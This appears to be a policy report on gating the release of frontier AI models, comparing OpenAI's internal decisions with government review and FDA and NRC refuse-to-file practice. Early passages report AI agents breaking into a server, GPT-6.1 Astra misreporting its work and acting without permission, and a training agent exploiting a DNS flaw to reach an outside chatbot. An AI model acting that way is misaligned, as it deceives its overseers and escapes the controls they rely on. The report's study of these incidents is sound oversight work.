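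Vetting works best against malicious users and does much less to stop a model from misbehaving on its own. A trustworthy security researcher could give Astra a harmless task and still see it break into somebody's server. OpenAI's framework therefore treats malicious users and misaligned models as separate problems, each with its own safeguards.

Limits on access also hinder defenders. Nick Mo, who runs Ridge Security Technology, told Infosecurity Magazine that attackers already use open-weight models with similar capabilities and no safeguards. If he is right, restricting legitimate customers mainly slows down the people who repair flaws. That is a good reason to vet defenders quickly, but a weaker reason to give everyone access. Attackers would have little use for Astra if the available open-weight models really matched it.

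### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was simpler in one respect, because OpenAI had the evidence, and it showed that the model was less honest about its work than GPT-6 Astra and more likely to act without permission. Limiting it to vetted users wouldn't have solved this, since it might have misled them too. OpenAI held it back and in November cited it as an example of a model that needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

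The Preparedness Framework helps explain why such results matter for a model this capable. A developer can argue that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm because it has shown very few signs of deception, or because it reliably follows instructions that rule out harm. GPT-6.1 Astra's results count against both arguments. OpenAI would then have to rely on oversight and on restricting the model's access, and both are harder to guarantee once customers use the model on their own computers.

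In September, OpenAI had also lost some confidence in its containment. On the 20th, an agent in a training exercise sent questions to an outside chatbot by using a flaw in the environment's DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent layers of blocking.

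OpenAI has since built a central control system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This is an improvement, but most of the delay in September seems to have come before anyone gave the order. A file that includes the 35-second figure should also include how long staff take to decide to give the order.

### The White House's confidential tests

A government gate could reduce developers' power to judge their own evidence, but the American one is voluntary. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. He had called off signing an earlier order because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

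The White House finalised its testing framework by the beginning of August, but in September it had not published the framework or said when it would. Outsiders couldn't tell which standards the models had to meet, or what the testers would do if a company sent them an incomplete file. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework.

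Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of the review, or even disclose whether a company took part. Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted Astra, and called the process "productive". If another company releases a model without mentioning a review, the public can't tell whether the model did well, did badly or was never submitted.

The government has a good case for keeping its test questions secret, since some of them might help an attacker. But it could publish the list of evidence it asks for, the time its testers need and what they do when a test is missing. None of this procedural information would help anyone build a weapon.

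### China's compulsory registration

China requires a security assessment and registration for public generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which include most general chatbots, so the company doesn't make the release decision alone. These rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, have been in force since August 2023. They don't apply to a model that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in China, so they wouldn't have covered a break-in during internal testing.

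In its 2024 Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service, China's cybersecurity standards committee told providers what the assessment should contain. A national version followed in 2025. The 2024 text lists 31 risks and requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions about them. The assessor draws at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90 percent of the service's answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a sample it should answer.

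Registration then takes four steps:

1. The provider tests the service, or hires someone to test it, and writes an assessment report.
2. It sends the report to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling training data.
3. The provincial office reviews the file, and may try out the service, before it forwards the application to the national office.
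4. If the national office accepts the application, the service receives a number and appears on a public list.

The measures refer providers to China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms for the filing procedure. Under Article 25 of those rules, officials have 30 working days to register a complete file. If documents are missing, they must refuse registration and explain why within the same period. In effect, officials check whether the file is complete, and the provider can add what is missing and apply again.

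The fixed percentages make the requirements easy to understand, but they don't account for how serious a failure is. A service could give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass, whether those answers contained mild insults or something much worse. China's procedure is strict about whether a file is complete, but it might not reveal that Heron's biology trial is missing. Most of the 31 risks concern content, such as threats to state power, discrimination and violations of privacy. A complete file may contain little evidence about catastrophic risk, because a provider can meet all the percentages without finding out whether a novice could use its model to make a weapon.

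### Can a company waive its own rules?

Critics of internal gates argue that a company under commercial pressure will relax any rule it wrote and enforces itself. John Strand, owner of the security firm Black Hills Information Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that AI companies had warned everyone else more than a year earlier that safeguards were needed but hadn't put them in place themselves. He wants meaningful outside oversight.

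The companies' written rules give him some support. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve safety frameworks, the median was 18 percent and Anthropic's scored highest at 34 percent. A company that matched the best practice among its rivals on every point would score 54 percent, so immature science isn't the only reason for the low scores. Stelling and colleagues also found that most frameworks don't make clear who has the final decision or a veto, and that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry gradually lower its standards.

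Astra is a useful test of the objection. For a Critical model, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. In August OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of its new controls. This didn't necessarily break the rule, because OpenAI only suspected then that Astra was Critical. When it confirmed this on 1 September, it also described the safeguards that such a model needs. The rule may have worked as intended, but OpenAI both wrote the standard for ending the halt and judged whether it had met that standard.

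A company can also narrow a promise without openly withdrawing it. thezvi observes that when OpenAI announced its agreements with outside evaluators in November, it didn't mention Altman's much broader pledge of employee-level access.

The law may not cover a waived rule either. California requires a large developer to comply with its published framework, but OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework for that purpose, not its Preparedness Framework. The two overlap in places. If OpenAI broke a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, the state would probably have to rely on a different law, such as the one against unfair business practices.

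OpenAI's best reply to critics who predict that a company will always put its launch first is that it has repeatedly stopped work to its own disadvantage. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said in August that workloads couldn't proceed until they met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI also says it paused training in September, although this put it at a competitive disadvantage and it didn't know whether other labs applied comparable standards. The critics' prediction also doesn't explain why GPT-6.1 Astra didn't go on sale.

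These cases are good evidence that an internal gate can stop a model, but poor evidence of how often gates fail to stop models they should, because a company is more likely to announce a pause than a waiver. Some of the pauses also came after an agent had escaped. The GPT-6.1 Astra case is more persuasive because OpenAI found the problem in its own tests and acted before customers had the model.

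OpenAI also replies that it wants outsiders to set more of the rules. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen the public institutions that evaluate models before deployment. OpenAI has called for international standards that define high-quality evidence, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Around the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed requiring companies to prove that their safeguards are sufficient whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit.

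The last proposal would put the burden of proof on the developer, as the "cannot rule out" finding did for Astra. But it leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that the company's published perplexity figures come from its internal code and that outsiders can't verify them. If the limits depended on such figures, the developer would still control the evidence used to decide whether it had reached a limit.

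Some discretion is reasonable, as Stelling and colleagues accept, because nobody can specify in advance every test a future model will need. A developer could keep that discretion and still disclose when it uses it. OpenAI already promises to acknowledge publicly if it lowers its safeguards because a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable ones. It could make the same promise about every departure from its framework, including any test it skipped or any decision by the chief executive to reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice.

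## Refusing to review an incomplete application

An outside authority can refuse to review a file that is missing a test. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug in the United States, published guidance on such refusals as early as 1993. The agency has 60 days to decide whether a new application is complete enough to review. If it isn't, the company normally has to fix the application before the agency evaluates the drug.

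### The FDA's first 60 days

Before a company submits an application for a new type of drug, it meets with the FDA to agree on what a complete application will contain. A few minor parts may arrive up to 30 days late, but everything else should be there on the first day. Under the FDA's *Good Review Practice*, a manual for staff in its drug centre, a company can't submit a thin application and add to it piece by piece.

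The filing review then goes as follows:

1. Reviewers from each discipline, such as toxicology or statistics, go through their part of the application with a checklist. They also look up what the FDA told the company while it was developing the drug.
2. If they find a gap that the company could easily fix, they tell it as early as possible and set a deadline. Examples are a missing form, a navigation problem in the electronic file, or a small amount of data that the company collected but didn't send.
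3. The reviewers meet by day 30 for a priority application, or by day 45 for a standard one. The director of the division decides.
4. By day 60, the FDA either files the application, which means that the full review goes ahead, or sends a refuse-to-file letter. The letter separates the reasons for refusal from any other concerns.
5. The company can repair the application and resubmit it, and the FDA then makes a new filing decision. Alternatively, it can ask within 30 days for an informal conference, and afterwards insist on a full review of the application. This is called filing over protest, and the FDA has to agree to it.

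Reviewers don't offer the company a chance to fix small gaps if a serious one will lead to refusal anyway. Serious gaps include having no well-controlled trial or, for a drug that people would take for years, no animal cancer studies. The FDA may also refuse an application if the company finished its plan for analysing a trial after seeing which patients got the drug. Reviewers treat a section as missing if they can't open or understand it.

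A refusal can also be partial. According to the FDA's draft guidance for companies, *Refuse to File* (2017), the agency may review an application for one use of a drug and refuse the part that covers another. An AI authority could do the same with Heron, the imaginary model with no biology trial. It might review the request to offer Heron on the developer's own servers but not the request to publish the weights.

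### How refusal differs from rejection

When the FDA completes a review and decides not to approve a product, it sends a different letter, called a complete response. The FDA's *SOPP 8404* (2024), the refusal procedure for vaccines and other biological products, describes a refusal to file as an early signal and not a final judgement of the product's scientific merits. If a trial shows only a small benefit, reviewers have to weigh that benefit against the risks in a full review, which they can't do if there is no trial.

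The FDA acknowledges that many problems are neither clear grounds for refusing to review an application nor clearly matters for the full review, and that the decision often depends on how large the gap in the application is. It can also depend on earlier conversations with the company. Suppose a company measures a drug's success in a questionable way. If the FDA never objected, the question normally waits for the full review, but if it had told the company that the measure was unacceptable, it may refuse to review the application.

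A company can also explain why it left out a study or why it could do the study after approval. The reviewers must then decide whether the explanation is adequate, which makes the FDA's filing review more flexible than a simple completeness check. But the more judgement the reviewers use, the more easily a company can dispute the result.

### What happened to 98 refused applications

Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, examined ten years of refusals by the FDA's drug centre. They worked for the FDA, so they could read letters the public can't, but they were also studying their own employer's decisions.

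Between 2008 and 2017, the FDA received 2,475 applications of the kinds studied and refused to review 98, or 4.0 percent. It refused 6.2 percent of new drug applications and 1.9 percent of applications to use an approved drug for a new purpose or group of patients. Five applications received two refusal letters each, for a total of 103 letters.

The letters gave 644 reasons for refusal, and 84.5 percent of them were scientific problems, not just missing paperwork. Problems with a drug's chemistry and manufacture accounted for 125 reasons, safety for 102 and efficacy for 94. In 27 of the letters, the FDA noted that the company hadn't followed its earlier advice, most often about the design of a trial.

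Chahal and colleagues checked what had become of the applications by July 2019:

| Outcome | Applications | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Company resubmitted | 53 of 98 | 182 days after the letter |
| FDA approved the resubmission | 38 of those 53 | 784 days after the original submission |
| Company had not resubmitted | 37 of 98 | 2,245 days since the first letter |
| Company filed over protest | 4, none approved | 165.5 days until filing |

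The groups overlap slightly, so they can't be added up. Six more companies withdrew their applications after the letter without resubmitting.

The 38 approvals are 39 percent of all the applications the FDA refused and 72 percent of those that were resubmitted. The higher figure doesn't show that repairs usually lead to approval, because companies were probably more likely to resubmit if they had a promising drug and enough money to fix the gaps.

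The study by Chahal and colleagues also cannot show whether refusal delayed good drugs. The resubmitted drugs took about 16 to 18 months longer to win approval than the average for all drugs and biological products that the FDA reviewed in 2018. However, their applications were weaker from the start, and some would have needed a second round of review even if the FDA had initially accepted them. A fair test would compare refused applications with similar ones that the FDA accepted for review, matched on features such as priority and number of review rounds, but the study had no such comparison group.

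They suggest that filing over protest may not be worthwhile, since none of the four companies that tried it won approval. Four cases are very few, though, and by the calculation used earlier for Heron's safeguard tests, the true success rate could be as high as about 53 percent. Even if companies rarely win, the right to protest may be useful because officials know that a company can force them to review an application they refused.

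### Letters that other applicants can't read

The law generally prohibits the FDA from disclosing a refusal while the drug remains unapproved, so the public depends on the company to disclose it. Chahal and colleagues found that companies disclosed only 16 of the 103 letters and about 5 percent of the reasons (35 of 644). No company published a full letter. Companies with shares traded in the United States disclosed a third of their letters, while private companies disclosed one of 35.

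The FDA sometimes publishes a redacted refusal letter after it approves the drug. It had done so for 29 of the 38 applications it later approved, a median of 34 months after the refusal. In July 2019, 66 of the 103 letters were still secret.

This secrecy wastes effort. If the FDA refuses a company's application because its trial measured the wrong thing, a rival with a similar trial could spend another year making the same mistake. The published letters are also unrepresentative, since the FDA releases them only for drugs it eventually approved. A company wanting to know which gaps are hardest to repair would learn more from the applications that were never resubmitted. In 2010, an FDA report recommended that the agency disclose refusals and their contents when it issues them, but the agency hadn't adopted the recommendation when the study appeared.

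An AI authority could publish its refusals much more easily than most of the evidence in the file. A notice such as "The application contains no trial with novices" wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, and every other developer would learn from it what the authority expects. The developer might object that the notice reveals an unreleased product. The authority could leave out the names, but there are so few frontier developers that people would probably guess who had applied.

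### Oklo's 22 months

In March 2020 the American company Oklo applied to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a licence to build and operate Aurora, a very small reactor of a new type, at the Idaho National Laboratory. Like the FDA, the NRC checks whether an application is complete before it starts a full technical review. NRC staff found significant gaps in Oklo's application.

Normally the NRC would have sent Oklo a list of the gaps and held the application for up to six months while the company filled them. If Oklo couldn't do so in time, it would have had the chance to withdraw. Instead, the NRC accepted the application in June 2020. World Nuclear News' *NRC to begin first-of-a-kind licence review* reports the NRC's reasons: there was little precedent for what an application for such a novel reactor should contain, and reactor innovation was in the national interest.

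The NRC divided the work into two steps. It would first spend about five months getting the missing information on four basic issues, and then set a schedule for the full review. The NRC's *Oklo Inc* (2022), the letter in which it eventually denied the application, describes what happened. Two of the issues were still open 19 months later:

- Oklo hadn't explained in enough detail how it chose the worst accident that it considered credible for Aurora.
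- It hadn't shown how it decided which equipment was essential to safety. It claimed that Aurora needed no specially classified safety equipment to control the nuclear reaction, remove heat or contain radioactive material, and the NRC couldn't tell how it had reached that conclusion.

The NRC held public meetings, examined internal documents and sent formal questions. In December 2020 Oklo asked the NRC to pause the review. The company submitted two reports in July 2021, and the NRC found that they described general concepts instead of methods others could repeat. Staff listed eight areas that needed more information, held three more meetings and concluded that the revised reports contained no substantive new information. On 6 January 2022, almost 22 months after Oklo applied, the NRC denied the application.

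The NRC made no finding on Aurora's design when it denied the application, just as the FDA doesn't judge a drug's safety when it refuses to review an incomplete application. It left Oklo free to apply again but warned that it wouldn't accept another incomplete application. Oklo later went through a readiness assessment, in which NRC staff look at an applicant's material before it files, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Oklo advances licence application for Aurora powerhouse*.

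### When a gate accepts a thin file

The NRC knew about the gaps when it accepted the application. Under its usual procedure, it would have given Oklo until about December 2020 to fill them. By accepting the application, the NRC committed its staff to another 13 months of work, and the full review never began.

Accepting the application also made it harder for outsiders to take part. In *Emergency Petition*, Curran (2020) asked the NRC, on behalf of 28 environmental and civic groups, to suspend the case. The public had 60 days to request a hearing, and each request had to identify specific faults in the application. The groups argued that this was unfair while Oklo and the NRC were still working out what the application should contain. The groups opposed the project, but the NRC's denial of the application confirmed that the gaps were serious. It didn't confirm their claim that the NRC had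 broken its own rules, which the NRC says gave it some flexibility.

The NRC had a reasonable case for trying. An authority that has never seen a product of this type can't easily list everything it needs, and it may learn what to ask for only by working with the applicant. The NRC and Oklo settled one of the four issues, how to deal with regulations that Oklo thought didn't apply to Aurora. Much of the delay was also Oklo's choice, since the technical review was on hold at its request about half the time.

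But an authority can have those conversations without accepting the application, either before the company applies or in a fixed period after which the application lapses. Once it has accepted a file, each further request looks small next to the work it has already done, and denying the application means admitting that the work achieved nothing. An AI authority would be under similar pressure with the first model of a new kind, particularly if the government had told it to encourage innovation.

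### Moderna and the meaning of "complete"

A refusal can also go wrong. On 10 February 2026, the vaccine maker Moderna disclosed that the FDA had refused to review its application for an mRNA flu vaccine. Moderna had tested the vaccine on more than 40,000 people aged 50 and over, and it worked better than a standard flu vaccine. Vinay Prasad, the FDA's vaccine chief, objected that the comparison was unfair for people aged 65 and over, because US health officials recommend stronger flu vaccines for them. According to The Spokesman-Review's *FDA won’t review Moderna application for first mRNA-based flu vaccine*, Prasad raised no specific concern about the vaccine's safety or efficacy in his letter.

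In NPR's *FDA reverses course on Moderna flu shot* (2026), Moderna said that the FDA had accepted the trial's design 18 months earlier, and that the company had also submitted data from a separate comparison with a high-dose vaccine. A government spokesman replied that Moderna had refused to follow clear FDA guidance from 2024. The FDA leaves "nuances of study design" to a full review but can refuse an application that omits critical data. The choice of comparison therefore belonged in a full review if the FDA had accepted the design, but refusal was easier to justify if Moderna had ignored a clear requirement.

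The FDA reversed its decision eight days after Moderna disclosed it. Moderna had split its application by age. It still sought full approval for people aged 50 to 64, but only accelerated approval, which requires a further study, for those aged 65 and over (Fierce Biotech, *FDA accepts filing for Moderna flu vaccine after swift rethink*). The FDA approved the vaccine in August (Dent, 2026, *FDA approves Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine after initially refusing to review it*).

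The approval doesn't prove that the refusal was wrong, since Moderna had asked for less the second time and promised another study. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, described such letters as part of a conversation with the company. But they could have talked during the filing review, or the FDA could have raised the problem in a full review. Jesse Goodman, who once held Prasad's job, asked why the FDA hadn't simply reviewed the vaccine and discussed any gaps in public. Rena Conti, a health economist at Boston University, called the agency's decisions chaotic. Moderna said more than $1 billion had been invested in the vaccine, including up to $750 million from the asset manager Blackstone. Other companies and investors may hesitate to pay for large trials if they can't rely on what the FDA tells them beforehand.

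The FDA had reversed such a refusal before Moderna's case. *Filing Review is About More Than Checking the Boxes; or Is It?*, a commentary by the law firm AGG, describes a psychiatric drug whose application the FDA refused to review because it wanted more trials. The FDA withdrew the refusal later the same month, although the company said it had supplied no new data. AGG suggests that the agency may sometimes refuse an application to avoid reviewing a drug it already expects to reject. If so, the FDA is judging the drug on its merits without the full review that should support that judgement.

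### What refusal saves and what it costs

Refusal saves reviewers' time, and it tells a company about a serious gap within weeks. Whether it also saves the company time depends on what the reviewers would have decided. Suppose that a completeness check of Heron's file takes 10 days, a full review takes 80 and the missing biology trial takes 70:

| | Refused on day 10 | Accepted on day 10 |
|---|---|---|
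| If reviewers would approve Heron without the trial | Approval on day 170 | Approval on day 90 |
| If reviewers would insist on the trial | Approval on day 170 | Rejection on day 90, approval on day 250 |

Refusal costs the developer 80 days in the first case and saves it 80 in the second. In general, if *p* is the chance that the reviewers would insist on the trial, refusal saves time on average when

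*p* > (trial + check) / (trial + check + review)

With these numbers, *p* has to be above 50 percent. If the trial took a year, it would have to be above about 82 percent. Considering delay alone, an official should therefore be more certain before refusing a file over a slow test than over a quick one. The calculation assumes that the developer doesn't start the trial until someone demands it. A sensible developer would start earlier, and refusal would then cause less delay.

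The calculation also leaves out the harm that delay does to everyone else. While an application waits, patients go without a drug that might have helped them, and hospitals or software firms would go without Heron. But during that time, nobody outside the company is exposed to a product whose risks it hasn't measured.

Officials may still be reluctant to refuse. A company that thinks a refusal is unfair will complain within days, as Moderna did, while an authority's mistake in accepting a bad file may go unnoticed for more than a year, as with Oklo. In the FDA's vaccine centre, staff who recommend a refusal must brief the centre's director and other senior leaders before it becomes final. The briefing probably prevents some hasty refusals, but it also means reviewers must explain more when they refuse a weak application than when they accept it.

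Refusal protects people less well from AI than from drugs or reactors. Oklo couldn't run Aurora without a licence, but Heron's developer could keep using the model internally after a refusal, and might use it more while waiting for the biology trial. An authority that refuses an AI file would therefore also need the power to limit how the developer uses the model until it applies again.

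## Whether published requirements improve submissions

Refusing an incomplete file is fairer if the developer could have known what a complete one looks like. But files may not improve just because an authority publishes its requirements. Several published lists of what AI developers should disclose already exist, and most developers still disclose little.

### What developers publish now

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, looked for safety results for 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine large Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent. According to The Indian Express, the researchers could match a published safety result to 31 of the models, or 3.6 percent. Only nine models had one by launch, and the researchers found no safety disclosure for 813.

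Only specific results counted, such as how often a model produced harmful output or how well it resisted jailbreaks. DeepSeek's general statement that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks wouldn't qualify. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that the researchers also didn't extend a main model's result to its variants. A company that released a model in ten sizes but published tests of only the largest would score one out of ten. The 857 releases include 116 research models and probably many minor versions that few people use, so 3.6 percent may understate disclosure about the models that matter most. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, and some of the Chinese companies may have tested their models privately.

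More worryingly, it also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of dangerous capabilities across cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. Minor versions can't explain that, but China's rules may explain part of it, since they don't require developers to publish risk assessments based on a model's capabilities. Developers can volunteer for outside tests, but a company that expects a bad result can decline to take part. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes one such programme, in which a state research institute invites companies to register their models, tests them, issues certificates and publicises the results.

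Documentation is also thin in the 100 Hugging Face model cards that Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) reviewed in *AI Transparency Atlas*. More than 90 percent covered the model's architecture and computing needs, about 65 percent covered safety evaluation and about 20 percent covered interpretability. The researchers write that safety-critical categories often appear in fewer than half of the cards, but of the categories they give figures for, only interpretability falls below half. Depth is the bigger problem, since many cards that mentioned safety tests described them superficially. The cards also used 97 different headings for information about how to use a model. A standard template would quickly make the headings consistent, but a developer could still write one vague sentence under each.

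A company's transparency score also depends on the criteria used. Mamirov and colleagues had AI systems score public documents, with 45 percent of the marks for critical risks and safety evaluation. xAI scored about 80 percent, among the highest results. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which also covers subjects such as training data, computing power and the model's effects on society, gave xAI 14 out of 100.

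The index's average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* cautions that both the criteria and the group of companies changed in 2025, so that year's score isn't directly comparable with the 2024 score. Some companies did become more secretive, though. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it didn't.

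The earlier rise is more useful for judging published requirements, because the 100 indicators stayed the same. In 2023 the researchers scored only what companies had already made public. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. These disclosures can't all be credited to the published list, because the researchers also approached companies directly, discussed the answers with many of them over several months and published their scores next to those of their rivals. Companies might have ignored the list if it had only been posted on a website.

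### After California's laws took effect

A good test of SB 53 would grade release reports from the same developers, before and after January 2026, against the same criteria. The nearest available comparison is much cruder and uses the overall safety grades that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute gives AI companies. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) used evidence up to 8 November 2025, shortly before the law took effect, and its *AI Safety Index* (2026) followed in July.

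| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| xAI | D | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | D | F |

The first five grades belong to American companies, which SB 53 is most likely to cover. One of these grades rose, two fell and two stayed the same. Of the three Chinese companies' grades, two fell and one stayed the same. If the law had greatly improved American companies' safety work, they should have pulled further ahead of the Chinese companies. But the grades cover much more than release reports, including current harms and preparations for far more powerful AI, so the reports could have improved a lot without changing a company's grade.

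Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish information about their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) looks at what companies posted when the law took effect. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published documents. OpenAI's short document named broad sources, such as public data and data from partners. Anthropic tried to cover every item in the law and added some detail about how it obtained and processed the data. The law probably explains the timing of the documents, but their level of detail still varied.

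A rule can also require the wrong thing. SB 53, for example, requires developers to justify changes to a safety framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' frameworks. Readers couldn't clearly identify 64 percent of the material changes from the developers' own accounts of their revisions. For 30 percent, the accounts didn't mention even the general type of commitment that had changed. Developers left out 70 percent of weakened commitments and 52 percent of strengthened ones.

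An AI system did most of the first round of coding, and no human coded the changes independently of Zhu, so these percentages are estimates. Some of the revisions predate SB 53. But the study shows how a company could comply with the law without helping readers. In its compliance document, Anthropic promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days, in words that closely follow the statute. A justification explains why the framework changed, but readers may still have to find the changes themselves.

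When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy to version 3.1, it published a marked-up copy that showed all five material changes. Readers who had only the changelog and version history would have missed two of those changes or learned of them only vaguely. A law could require a marked-up copy, which would take the developer almost no work to produce. An authority that publishes requirements should therefore specify the document it needs, because companies may supply only what it asks for.

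### The FDA publishes its checklists

The FDA's drug centre has released the checklists its reviewers use to decide whether an application is complete. RAPS's *FDA publishes NDA filing checklist to avoid application derailments* describes checklists for disciplines including biostatistics and clinical pharmacology.

The FDA expects the release to prevent avoidable refusals, but its announcement reports no measured effect. Its figures do suggest that prevention would be worthwhile. The drug centre refused more than 200 applications in ten years, and companies whose drugs had a new active ingredient took 426 days on average to resubmit. If the checklists prevented one refusal in ten, about two companies a year would avoid a delay that can exceed 12 months.

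A checklist should work well for catching forgotten forms. It will do less to prevent a badly designed trial, unless the company reads it years before applying. In 26 percent of the refusal letters from 2008 to 2017, the FDA noted that the company had ignored advice it received in person. Publishing that advice probably wouldn't have changed those companies' minds, but it would most help a small company that never thought to ask. The FDA also warns that the checklists aren't necessarily comprehensive, so a company could complete one and still be refused.

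The agency published its checklists for generic drugs earlier, so researchers could use generics as a comparison group. They could check whether refusals of new drug applications fell after the new checklists came out, and whether refusals of generics fell over the same years. If both fell by a third, something other than the new checklists would probably be responsible. If only refusals of new drugs fell, the checklists would be a more likely cause, although researchers would still need to rule out a change in how strictly reviewers applied them.

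Acceptance rates for medical devices are harder to interpret. At the end of 2012, the FDA issued a "refuse to accept" policy for the most common type of device application, in which a company argues that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The policy gave companies a checklist and gave staff 15 days to return incomplete applications. A new agreement on industry fees had taken effect a few months earlier, with more money for reviewers and a more formal process for early meetings with companies. If acceptance rates later rose, it could be because companies learned from the checklist, from having an application returned or from the meetings. A low rate in the first year wouldn't show that applications had got worse, because staff had previously accepted many incomplete ones for review.

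Since October 2023, most of these applications have had to use an electronic template that flags missing answers before the company submits. The template also replaced the old acceptance check with a technical screening. An acceptance rate close to 100 percent could therefore mean only that the software had stopped companies from leaving answers blank.

For generic drugs, the main confounder is the application fee, which companies began paying in October 2012. In 2014 the FDA finalised its guidance on when it would refuse to receive an application. The agency refunds only 75 percent of the fee if it refuses an application, so companies have a reason to check their files carefully even if they learn nothing new from the guidance. From 2017 the FDA also offered more meetings to developers of complex generics. Comparing complex products with simple ones before and after that change could help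 to separate the effect of the meetings from that of the guidance, which applied to both.

### What medical journals learned

There is better evidence from medical journals on whether publishing requirements is enough. CONSORT, first published in 1996, lists what a report of a randomised trial should contain. A Cochrane review by Turner and colleagues (2012) compared trial reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT with reports in journals that didn't. Reports in endorsing journals were more complete on 25 of 27 measures, but only five of the differences were statistically significant. The largest effect was on whether reports adequately explained how the researchers had kept the next patient's treatment secret from the people enrolling patients. Reports in endorsing journals were 81 percent more likely to do so.

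Endorsement may not have caused all of this. Journals that endorse CONSORT may already have had stricter editors and better authors. Some do little more than mention the guideline in their instructions to authors, while others ask for a completed checklist.

In a trial reported by Hair and colleagues (2019), the journal *PLOS ONE* randomly assigned more than 1,600 manuscripts on animal research either to its usual process or to one that also required authors to complete a checklist based on the ARRIVE reporting guidelines. None of the published papers in either group fully complied with the guidelines. The checklist improved reporting on only one item, the animals' living conditions. Hair and colleagues concluded that asking for a completed checklist wasn't enough, and suggested stricter editorial policies or a focus on a few key items.

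The Nature journals tried something closer to that in 2013 by combining a checklist with more editorial scrutiny. The NPQIP Collaborative Group (2019) checked whether animal studies reported four basic features of their design, including randomisation and blinding. The share that reported all the relevant features rose from zero to only about one in six, while the share among similar papers from other publishers barely changed. The study wasn't randomised, so the journals' other reforms may have contributed to the rise.

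An AI authority shouldn't expect a checklist to improve submissions much if nobody sends inadequate answers back to developers. This is also true of STREAM, however well its criteria are written.

### When silence counts against a developer

If readers always assumed the worst about missing results, developers would have a reason to publish without any legal duty. Suppose three developers have safety scores of 90, 60 and 30. Each knows its own score and can publish it or stay silent, but can't lie. Readers know the three possible scores, and give every silent developer the average score of those who stay silent:

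| Silent developers | How readers score silence | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 60 and 30 | 60 | The developer with 90, by 30 points |
| 60 and 30 | 45 | The developer with 60, by 15 points |
| 30 | 30 | Nobody |

Of three developers, the one with the best score publishes so that readers don't treat it as average. Readers then expect a lower average from the other two, so the second-best developer publishes as well. Only the worst stays silent, and readers can work out its score anyway. Economists call this unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out the basic argument in separate papers in 1981.

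The argument fails if publishing is too burdensome. Suppose preparing a report is as bad for a developer as losing 20 points. The best developer still publishes because it gains 30. The second-best would gain only 15, so neither it nor the worst publishes, and readers score both at 45. If the burden exceeds 30 points, nobody publishes. The burden could be a laboratory trial, a delayed launch or help for a rival, so a reporting template that is easy to complete could matter even if it doesn't improve the underlying tests.

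It also fails if some developers haven't tested their models. Suppose three untested developers join the example, with true scores of 90, 60 and 30, but nobody knows which developer has which score. The tested developers with 90 and 60 publish. The one with 30 stays silent, and readers assign each of the four silent developers their average score of 52.5. The tested developer therefore gains 22.5 points by not publishing. A requirement to list every test, including those the developer didn't run, would let readers distinguish this developer from the untested ones.

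Real readers may also be too trusting. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) gave one player a secret number from 1 to 5. The player could reveal it truthfully or say nothing, and earned more if a second player guessed a high number. The second player earned more for an accurate guess. The first players usually revealed high numbers and withheld low ones. When a number was withheld, the second players guessed too high on average because they weren't suspicious enough of silence. Repeated feedback made them more sceptical, but people who choose a chatbot rarely get such feedback and may never find out what a missing biology test would have shown.

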